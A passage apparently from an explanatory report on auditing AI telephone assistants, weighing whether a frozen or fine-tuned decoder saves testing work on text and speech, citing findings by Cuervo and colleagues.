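However, the reusable results may cover little of what the buyer needs. A telephone assistant rarely receives text alone, and a frozen decoder needs all the same tests on recordings as a fine-tuned one. Text benchmarks are often the part of an audit that takes the least work, because they run automatically. Fine-tuning may not change their results much either. Cuervo and colleagues found that their training changed the decoder's text predictions but had limited effect on its average text scores. A fine-tuned decoder may also cope better with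 unfamiliar recordings, leaving fewer failures to investigate.

A frozen decoder therefore saves the auditor work if the system also handles many text requests, or if the decoder has already been through expensive safety tests. If the system receives only speech, the auditor has about as much testing to do whether or not the decoder is frozen, but a frozen decoder still makes it easier to find out why a test failed.
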